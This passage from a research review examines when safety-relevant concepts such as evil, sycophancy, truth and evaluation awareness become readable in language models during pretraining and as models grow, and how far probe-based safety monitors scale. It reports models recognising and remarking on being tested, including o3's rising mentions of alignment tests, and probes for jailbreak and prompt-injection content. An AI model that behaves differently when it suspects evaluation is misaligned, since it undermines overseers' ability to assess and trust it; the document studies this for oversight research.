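After pretraining, a chat model goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates example answers, preference training, where it learns to favour some answers over others, and reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for results. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out mainly during preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the directions and the later stages only adjust how strongly they show.

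The results from Apertus support this for most traits, but not for evil. Evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus chat model. The Apertus results also cannot confirm the early date, because the first checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training.

### The onsets on one axis

The table converts the dates to tokens. For the truth probe that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B, the date is when its score was halfway between chance and its best.

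| Concept | Model | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | OLMo-2 1B | 2.1 billion or less | 0.05% |
| Sentiment | OLMo-2 1B | 4.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Moral context, tested on an unseen kind of pair | OLMo-2 1B | 6.3 billion | 0.16% |
| Moral context, averaged over layers | OLMo-2 1B | 10.5 billion | 0.26% |
| Syntax | OLMo-2 1B | 12.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Evil | OLMo-3 7B | 13 billion or less | 0.22% |
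| Truth of preceding statements | Pythia-6.9B | 21 billion | 7% |

All of these onsets fall within the first 21 billion tokens, but they range from 0.05% to 7% of training, largely because the runs differ in length. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo-3 7B on about 6 trillion, so 13 billion tokens is over 4% of Pythia's training but only about 0.2% of OLMo-3 7B's.

The rows for OLMo-2 1B come from one model and one method, though even there the moral context has two dates. Comparisons between models are much looser because the models differ in size, training text and learning schedule, and because a probe and a persona vector require different things of the model.

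These concepts also do not form early compared with others. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia began to form at around 2.1 billion tokens, which is also when a probe could first detect morally loaded words in OLMo-2 1B. This evidence suggests that safety-relevant concepts form alongside the other things a model learns from text, in an order that depends on how easily they can be identified from the words.

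### Early in which sense?

The claim that safety-relevant concepts form early is strongest when "form" means that a probe can read them, but a successful probe can mislead. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a sufficiently wide network with random features. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe for loaded words already scored 59% before training. Probes can also fail when a network does represent the concept, because many overlapping features interfere, so a late onset may be as misleading as an early one.

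Information that a probe can read may also be unavailable to the model. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on small transformers that were learning eight tasks, including addition and sorting. On every task, a probe could read the correct answer from the network's activity at some checkpoints where the network could not yet produce it. Because the probe can to some extent learn the task itself, this shows that the necessary information was present, not that the network had solved the problem.

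In OLMo-2 1B, the representation of loaded words was almost as robust to noise by step 4,000 as it was at the end of training. The representation of moral context remained more fragile, but it kept getting more robust after accuracy had levelled off, with its rescaled critical noise rising from 4.1 to 5.9. Persona vectors changed direction throughout pretraining, most near the beginning, so anyone using them to monitor a model would have to refit them as training continued.

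There is much less evidence that models use these representations early. Steering does not show that a model relies on a direction in normal operation. Reblitz-Richardson came closer to testing normal use in OLMo-3 7B, by intervening on each layer and measuring the effect on the model's output for the moral sentences. The average effect was 0.01 before training, 7.84 halfway through the main stage of pretraining and 7.95 at the end. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the interventions may have disturbed more than the moral information. The experiment also covered only three checkpoints, so it does not show when in the first half of the main stage the effect grew.

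### Knowing that something is a test

Studies of evaluation awareness have mostly compared whole stages of training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined OLMo-3 7B and 32B after pretraining and after each later stage. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest real use or an evaluation. They then tested whether it separated honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages to a chatbot.

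It did so at some layers even in the models fresh from pretraining, so they could make some such distinction before they were trained as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer and changed the direction. The cosine between the directions before and after fine-tuning was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Later training stages hardly changed the direction again. Heidari and colleagues tested no checkpoints from earlier in pretraining, so the distinction could have formed at any point during it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) does not show when it formed either, because it compares models of different sizes.

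It is also unclear what the direction represents, and the early signal may be little more than recognition of what exam questions look like. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested ordinary probes on prompts that looked like benchmark questions but came from a real-use setting. At every layer tested, the probes classified more than 94% of these prompts as evaluations. They also missed evaluations written in a casual style. Probes did better when trained on examples that varied format and purpose separately. Heidari and colleagues matched the style of their 16 pairs, which reduces the problem, but their benchmark questions and user messages still differ in topic, style and length.

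After pretraining alone, models rarely mention that they might be in a test. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 harmful or adversarial requests to five pretraining checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Even at the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. The rate rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, fell after preference training and rose again by about half during reinforcement learning.

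At least part of the first rise looks like imitation. In a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test. The fall after preference training is harder to explain, because 8% of the preferred answers mentioned tests, against 1.6% of the rejected ones, which should have pushed the rate up. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model was imitating the preferred answers, most of which did not mention tests. A commenter on *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* replied that preference training responds to the difference between the two sets, so something else must have caused the fall. Another commenter pointed out that some of the counted remarks were about users testing the AI's limits, not developers evaluating it.

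The increase during reinforcement learning also occurs in a closed model, OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026) found that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities. But a model that starts to mention tests may already have been able to recognise them. In every model that Heidari and colleagues studied, the probe's score for a prompt only weakly predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19.

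### Refusal and deception

Bharadwaj and Kirk also tracked refusals. They compared answers that mentioned a test with answers to the same question that did not, to keep the question's difficulty constant. The gap in refusal rates varied widely between checkpoints and seemed to grow during reinforcement learning. This is evidence about behaviour after pretraining, and it does not show when a representation of refusal formed.

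Overseers probably want early warning of deception more than of any other concept, but nobody appears to have published a study that tracks a representation of deception across pretraining checkpoints. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses probes to study how a model represents true and false answers under different instructions, but does not address when the representation formed.

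Persona vectors are the closest substitute. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define evil to include deceiving people, and sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. But their vectors come from stories about a character named Alex, so they show only that a model can portray a liar, not that it can represent one of its own statements as a lie.

Deception combines more parts than truth does, because lying involves a statement, what the speaker believes and an intention to mislead. The truth probe in Pythia-6.9B was still improving slightly at the end of training. A representation of deception that builds on truth could therefore form well after the dates in the table, unless the model learns to recognize deception earlier from stock phrases about liars. OLMo-3 7B has checkpoints about 4 billion tokens apart, so researchers could already test this with deceptive and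 honest statements that share the same words.

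## How concept representations change with model size

The smallest Pythia model represents each token with 128 numbers, and the largest uses 5,120. A concept direction found in the large model therefore has no exact counterpart in the small one. To compare the two, researchers have to translate between the models or fit a new probe to each. Either method can make a larger model look better for reasons mostly unrelated to concepts.

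### School subjects in ten Pythia models

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used the translation approach in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They ran 26,074 exam questions through the Pythia models and recorded the activity at the last token of each question. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the recordings from the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, allowing only the strongest features to be active for each question. A language model described each feature based on ten questions that activated it. The researchers kept the features whose descriptions reliably predicted which new questions would activate them, and matched these features to nine subjects, such as physics and law.

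Sawmya and colleagues then applied the same autoencoder to 24 earlier checkpoints of that model and to nine smaller models. During the first 1,000 training steps, fewer than 3% of the concepts were active. The share then rose in bursts, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps and ended above 99%. Across model sizes, the share jumped only once, from under 5% in models with up to 160 million parameters to about 95% in the 410-million-parameter model. They suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store such concepts.

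Part of this jump may come from the method. The features are directions in the largest model, so a smaller model could hold the same concept in a different direction and appear to lack it. To reduce this problem, Sawmya and colleagues looked for the rotation W that brings a smaller model's activity X closest to the largest model's activity X₁₂:

W* = argmin ‖XW − X₁₂‖

The rotation aligns the two sets of points as a whole, but individual concepts may still be misaligned. If a concept ends up at 60° to its feature, that feature responds at half strength, because cos 60° = 0.5. Another feature may then respond more strongly, and since only the strongest feature counts as active, the concept would be counted as absent. A slightly better alignment could therefore switch many concepts from absent to present.

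One check compared the angles between representations of pairs of questions in each smaller model with the same angles in the largest model. The correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, about the expected size. The same pattern would appear if the smaller models lacked the concepts, so the check cannot show whether they have them.

Two other results suggest that the autoencoder misses concepts that are present. Within the largest model, features found in the first layers mostly became inactive in the middle layers and active again at the last one. The middle layers presumably still represented the subject of the question, so its direction had probably changed. Comparing checkpoints raises a similar problem, because feature directions change during training and Sawmya and colleagues describe no rotation to correct for this. That could explain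 the temporary drop after step 20,000 and why most concepts became active long after step 1,000, even though most of the features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders began to form at that step.

The order in which the subjects appeared is also doubtful. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000. But the early subjects had 12 to 28 features each, and the late ones had three to seven. A subject with more features is more likely to have at least one active by chance. History had only three, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", and all three also counted towards economics and philosophy.

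Training a new probe for each model avoids the translation problem. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used such probes on Pythia models to read an association set up in the prompt. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 in models with at least a billion. Some information may therefore become available only above a certain size, although these probes read a single middle layer and could have missed it in other layers.

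Better translation between models may also help reveal what they share. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) transferred autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes, using maps that can stretch and shift activity as well as rotate it. It found that small and large models learn similar representation spaces.

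### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

The clearest disagreement about the effect of model size concerns evaluation awareness. In September 2025, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported a power law across four model families, with larger models distinguishing tests from real use more clearly. In June 2026, Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* found no such law within families.

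The two studies used nearly the same probes and data. Both derived a direction at each layer from 203 pairs of prompts that contrast evaluation with deployment. They tested each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances, and reported the best layer's score. The 2025 study measured how far the AUC was above or below 0.5, so a probe that ranked the two kinds of prompt backwards could score as well as one that ranked them correctly.

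The main difference is the choice of models. The 2025 study covered chat models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 is the only family it names with more than two sizes. Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 had two sizes each, and GPT-OSS had one. The largest Gemma 3 model did not fit the trend. The researchers left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. In the appendix, Qwen 2.5's scores did not rise with size.

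Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. A third study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the disagreement because it used similar probes on part of the same benchmark and separated base models from chat models. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer.

| Study | Models | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUC, in order of size |
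|---|---|---|---|
| Manek | Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Manek | Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Manek | Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Gemma 2, base | 2, 9 | 0.675, 0.755 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Gemma 2, chat | 2, 9 | 0.687, 0.707 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Gemma 3, base | 1, 4, 12 | 0.761, 0.773, 0.696 |
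| Nayan and colleagues | Gemma 3, chat | 1, 4, 12 | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |

Scores rise steadily with model size in the Gemma 3 chat models, the only family the 2025 study sampled densely, but not in the Gemma 3 base models. The direction of the trend is uncertain for Gemma 2, because Manek's score is lower for the 9-billion-parameter model than for the 2-billion-parameter model, while both of Nayan and colleagues' scores are higher. The evidence does not support a general power law or a general decline.

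Some of the variation is noise. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so noise could easily explain the difference between the two largest Qwen models. It is less likely to explain the drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Taking the best layer also favours large models slightly, because they have more layers to choose from.

Manek checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark. When given the first 60% of a question, the models did not reproduce the rest, and they predicted the benchmark's text less well than that of similar questions. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though the training data may still have included a good deal of text about AI testing.

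A more basic problem is that the probes may not be detecting an abstract representation. In both families with at least three sizes, Manek found that the best layer for probing was late in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that large models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best layer was the first of 48, and Manek recorded each layer's input, so the probe at that layer read only token embeddings.

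Manek took the direction from the tokens that answer a multiple-choice question, so at the first layer it can reflect only a difference between the embeddings of answers such as "A" and "B". This direction contains no information about evaluation, yet it reached an AUC of 0.754, apparently because the two kinds of prompt use different words. An AUC of about 0.75 on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model of any size represents being tested.

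The trend with size is slightly clearer in models' behaviour. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to classify conversations as evaluation or deployment. The AUC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

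There was also almost no correlation (−0.11) between how well a model classified conversations and how well a probe worked on it, so a scaling law for one of these measures of evaluation awareness would not predict the other.

### Six safety-relevant concepts from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei ran a much larger experiment so that they could predict how well a safety monitor would work on a new model. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples, in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. This pairing matters because a classifier that sees only which words occur reached an AUC of at least 0.70 on each of the 14 public safety datasets they could check.

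They tested 20 base models from five families. One probe reads the last token at a single layer. The other, CC++, reads every token at every layer. The measure is the probe error, E = 1 − AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a million labels, the error falls with model size N, in billions of parameters, as

E(N) = A N^(−α)

The table gives the fit for CC++ on the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. The last column is calculated from the fitted formula.

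| Concept | What differs within a pair | Error at 1 billion (A) | Change when size doubles | Error at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A correct or incorrect fact | 0.147 | −14% | 0.058 |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agrees with a true or false claim | 0.115 | −25% | 0.020 |
| General harm | A harmful request or a harmless near-copy | 0.054 | −25% | 0.009 |
| Jailbreak | The same requests inside text meant to defeat safeguards | 0.172 | −13% | 0.071 |
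| Prompt injection | The same requests inside data that an AI agent reads | 0.093 | −12% | 0.041 |
| Policy violation | A rule that the content breaks or does not break | 0.129 | −11% | 0.064 |

A second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels grows. B sets how quickly it falls, and the √N means larger models need fewer labels. For the concept of truth in Qwen 2.5, B is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.28 for the smallest model, 0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.075 for the largest. When each model is fitted separately, the smallest needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needs about 240.

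Researchers who compare model sizes using a few hundred labels could therefore think a concept emerges with scale when the smaller model only needs more examples. The choice of threshold has a similar effect. According to the first law, the truth probe passes an AUC of 0.85 at about 0.9 billion parameters and 0.90 at about 6 billion, but the way the error falls doesn't change at either size.

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next larger model. With the most labels, 72% of 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. This is a moderate success, since many of the errors are below 0.1. The median prediction was off by 19% of the true error, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. Across all numbers of labels, only 47% of predictions were within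 0.02 of the measured error.

Compared with assuming no change, the laws did better when predicting across larger gaps in model size. Laws fitted to models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted the errors at 32 and 72 billion to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

The constants do not carry over to a new family or task. For truth, doubling model size cuts the CC++ error by 24% in Qwen 3.5 and by 7% in Ministral 3. Slopes fitted to only a few sizes are unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted pairs of neighbouring Qwen 2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it stabilized only with about four sizes spanning a tenfold range. In the studies of evaluation awareness, the families with two or three sizes probably have too few to establish a trend, even with better probes.

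### New concept, cleaner representation or more dimensions?

A probe may score better on a larger model because the model has formed a concept that the smaller one lacks, because it represents the same concept more cleanly, or because the probe has more dimensions to use. These cases often produce similar measurements, but only in the first would overseers have had nothing to find in the smaller model.

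If a concept is new in larger models, probes on smaller models should stay near chance however many labels they are trained on. None of Wu and Wei's six tasks shows this pattern. For example, the truth probe already had an AUC of 0.82 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. The association that probes could detect only in the larger Pythia models is a better candidate for a new concept, although that result comes from one model family.

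Cleaner representations more easily explain the smooth decline in error. Error also falls during training, even though the number of dimensions is fixed. In OLMo-3 7B, the error of the last-token truth probe fell from 0.286 at step 10,000 to 0.151 at the end of the main stage of pretraining, and to about 0.11 after later stages.

Part of the improvement may come from knowledge instead. In a typical truth pair, one statement says that a named person served in the United States Army and the other says the Marine Corps. A model that has never learned which is correct cannot separate the true statement from the false one, however well it represents truth in general. For the sycophancy task, Wu and Wei kept only claims that a small Qwen model had judged correctly, and the error still fell by a quarter with each doubling. This suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation, though the small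 model could have judged some claims correctly by luck.

The number of dimensions is the hardest confound to remove. From the smallest to the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the last-token probe grows from 896 weights to 8,192, and CC++ grows from about 21,500 to 655,000. Greater width alone can let a probe detect a property, whether or not the model uses it. Wu and Wei score probes on new examples, which prevents memorised training labels from raising the scores but does not remove this effect of width.

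Wu and Wei's checks rule out some versions of this explanation. Models with the same number of layers but different sizes still differed in error, by about as much as the first law predicts. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not help, so the smaller models' probes were probably not too simple. Neither check held the width of the activity constant, and width predicted the truth error of a model left out of the fit slightly better than the number of parameters did.

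Qwen 2.5 includes two models with the same width, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. To reach an error of 0.05 on sycophancy, CC++ needed about 20,000 labels on the smaller model and 2,700 on the larger one. Width cannot explain this difference, but depth might, since the larger model has 64 layers and the smaller one has 48. For the last-token truth probe, however, the number of labels needed to get halfway was almost the same in both models, at 65 and 63. That probe needs fewer labels in larger models, perhaps more because of their width than their size.

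A more direct test would reduce every model's activity to the same number of dimensions and train a control probe at each model size. If the control improves with size as much as the real probe does, larger models may only be easier to probe. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes with random labels and random embeddings in models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, so such controls are practical.

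Comparisons between model sizes also need models at the same stage of training. In Qwen 2.5, the chat models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the last-token truth error of the base models. Under the law fitted to those base models, a model would need to be about 1.7 to 7 times larger to reduce error by this much.

### How far this is from the frontier

Sawmya and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion parameters, Manek up to 32 billion, and Wu and Wei up to 72 billion. Some models with public weights are more than five times the size of the largest of these, including the 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon and the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. The leading closed models are probably even larger, but their developers do not usually disclose sizes.

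Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear which size to put into the formula. For example, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters uses 3 billion for each token. Its last-token truth error was 0.044, while the formula for its family gives 0.028 for the total size and 0.089 for the active size. Wu and Wei found that mixture-of-experts models behave like ordinary models of an intermediate size, closer to the total.

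For evaluation awareness, the evidence from frontier models comes from their outputs. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models to classify 746 transcripts as evaluation or deployment, and does not measure their internal activity. Models' awareness of tests already causes practical problems. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

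## Whether emergence can be predicted before a capability appears

Scaling laws for probes extend a trend that smaller models already show. Overseers would also like to forecast abilities that no existing model has. A forecast might give the order in which a model forms a set of concepts, the training step at which it forms one of them, or the smallest model that forms it. It might also give the lead, which is the time between the concept becoming readable and a related capability appearing. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it could predict the order perfectly even if the model formed every concept ten times later than predicted.

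Theory has been best at predicting the order in which networks learn concepts. For artificial data, it also gives the number of examples a network needs. But nobody can calculate how strong the signal for deception is in web text, so researchers have looked for leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the ability or representation they are meant to predict. For oversight, what matters most is how far in advance an indicator changes, because that is the time available to respond.

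### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Typically, performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

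Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score answers can make steady improvement look like a sharp jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then about p¹⁰, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

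This explanation does not cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can change smoothly. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing and then began to rise.

A second smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the jump. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. But it can improve even when the model gets no better at identifying the right answer. A model with no information about which of four options is right averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in a random one, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

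Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. In some cases, when training is repeated, some runs acquire the ability and others don't, while the average over many runs changes gradually. A forecast should then give the probability that a model of a given size has the ability. Berti and colleagues also argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability is better evidence. Researchers have not yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities.

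A jump in performance would be easier to forecast if it came from the scoring, because a better measure would then show progress in smaller models. But someone still has to find that measure before the jump.

### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues proposed forecasting capabilities from a model's loss instead of its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when their losses were equal.

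Scores rose steadily from the beginning on eight benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token. Scaling laws predict the loss from model size and the amount of training text, so researchers can convert a known threshold into a model size or a training step.

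However, Du and colleagues found the threshold only after training models that crossed it. They also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, whose scores on the four benchmarks stayed close to chance. Nobody could have told from those models alone whether the scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2 or 1.8, or at all.

It is also unclear which abilities have a threshold. RACE, a reading test with much the same question format as MMLU, showed none. Du and colleagues suggest that only harder tasks have thresholds, which is plausible, but they give no rule for classifying a new task. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenizer. According to Berti and colleagues, the link between loss and performance can break down completely when the test material differs from the training material. None of the 12 benchmarks measured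 an internal representation, so we still don't know whether concepts form at a fixed loss.

### Fine-tuning a small model to reveal a coming ability

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, posed a stricter version of the problem, in which one has only models that score at chance on a task and must predict whether the next generation will do better.

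"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" (Snell et al., 2024) describes a method based on the finding that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data and fitted a curve to how the point of emergence moved. They then used the curve to predict where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks where larger open models had already succeeded, the method could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would show the ability.

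Four times the compute is roughly a model twice as large trained on twice as much text, so the warning covers a modest step. The result also holds only "in some cases", and a developer would need to know beforehand whether a new task was one of them. Still, this is the most direct of the methods for a dangerous capability that someone can already describe and collect examples of. It is less suited to concept representations, because fine-tuning a small model to recognise deception may create the representation instead of revealing one that was about to form.

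### Counting words that occur together

How often facts appear in the training text may predict when one kind of representation forms. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied factual relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They tested when a single linear map could turn a model's representation of the subject (the country) into a prediction of the object (the capital). This worked consistently once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text about 1,000 to 2,000 times for two models with six to seven billion parameters, and about 4,000 times for a model with one billion. It made little difference when in training the examples appeared.

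A count like this can be converted into a training step. If the pairs in a relation occur together 100 times per billion tokens on average, they reach 2,000 occurrences after 20 billion tokens, or about step 9,500 at Pythia's batch size. The method also gives a rough forecast for model size, because the larger models needed fewer examples. Some relations became linear with fewer occurrences, so the threshold is more reliable for predicting when a representation should be present than for ruling it out earlier.

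The method requires words that can be counted in a corpus. "France" and "Paris" are easy to find, but deception has no fixed pair of words, and a passage can describe a lie without using any word for lying. The coherence threshold from the theory of linear networks is just as hard to apply to deception.

### The local learning coefficient

Other researchers look for signs of change in the loss itself, without choosing a concept. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is to change a network's weights without making the loss much worse. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current one, then for small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

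V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

When λ is 10, halving ε shrinks the volume about a thousandfold, and when λ is 20, about a millionfold. A low λ therefore means that many different settings work almost equally well. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the samples stray.

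In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate in a small two-layer language model and divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The model first learned pairs of tokens, then longer runs, and later how to continue a repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues note that a refined version of the estimate can reveal the stages of individual parts of a network.

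The coefficient can show that a network is reorganising while its loss shows nothing unusual, but it doesn't show which concept is forming. Researchers identified the concepts by examining the network at each stage, and they located the boundaries between stages using the curve from the whole run. Overseers might be able to use the coefficient to decide when to run more specific tests.

### Concept Energy

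Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a November 2026 paper that introduced a measure called Concept Energy. They choose a concept and then measure how strongly the loss depends on the directions that represent it.

At each layer and checkpoint, a linear probe supplies a set of concept directions, U. For each position in a sample of text, they also calculate the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the activity at that position moved slightly in any direction. The share of the squared gradient that lies along the concept directions is

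π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. Optimization Engagement compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

To discount memorised words, Wang and colleagues subtract the engagement of a control probe:

CE = OE_real − OE_control

In Pythia-410M, for example, d is 1,024 and there are 15 directions for parts of speech, so 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real directions captured 5.9% and the control directions 2.9%, their engagement would be 2 and 1, respectively. The Concept Energy would then be 1, meaning that the loss would be about twice as sensitive to the real directions as to the control ones.

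Wang and colleagues calculated this at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, with the number of training steps roughly doubling from one checkpoint to the next. Of the 12 linguistic concepts they used, five concerned how often tokens occur or follow one another, four concerned syntax, such as parts of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. Concept Energy was close to zero for most concepts during the first 32 steps. From step 64 onwards, it was positive in 90% of measurements in Pythia-1B and 87% in Pythia-410M.

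They then compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in probe selectivity, averaged over layers. The peak came first for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for nine in Pythia-1B. They counted two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The result depends heavily on which feature of the curve one uses:

| Event on the Concept Energy curve | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after the rise in selectivity | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
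|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive area reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis is about when the loss first involves a concept. This choice is reasonable, but about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and the first of several peaks will tend to be early whatever causes them.

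The two measurements also share a probe, which could make their timing agree artificially. To check this, Wang and colleagues fitted separate probes for parts of speech in Pythia-410M on two halves of the data. The two events still came at the same time. But parts of speech was the only concept in that model for which Concept Energy had shown no lead, so we can't tell from this check whether the leads for the other 11 would remain with separate probes.

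An experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M is more relevant to capabilities because it also measured behaviour. Probe selectivity rose fastest around step 297, Concept Energy peaked around step 357, and the model's accuracy on a grammar test rose fastest around step 1,414. Both internal measures therefore changed more than 1,000 steps before the fastest improvement in behaviour, but Concept Energy was no earlier than the ordinary probe. In six comparisons, Concept Energy also peaked before the model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of tokens, pairs and triples.

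Researchers can recognise a peak in Concept Energy only after the curve has fallen. If the step number doubles between checkpoints, they cannot recognise a peak at step 512 until about step 1,000, when the probe score may already have risen. They also need the completed run to identify when selectivity rose fastest. Concept Energy might still give a useful warning if researchers used its initial rise, or a rule that needs only past checkpoints, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also caution that Concept Energy measures the sensitivity of the loss, not whether the model uses the concept. None of the 12 concepts was relevant to safety, and evidence of hidden progress in toy tasks cannot replace a test on a safety-relevant concept.

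### A sudden change in the loss trend

Forecasts from loss or from dates assume that the underlying trends hold. In November 2026, a trend at OpenAI turned out to have broken. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining. The post calls this loss log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the same quantity as the average loss per token.

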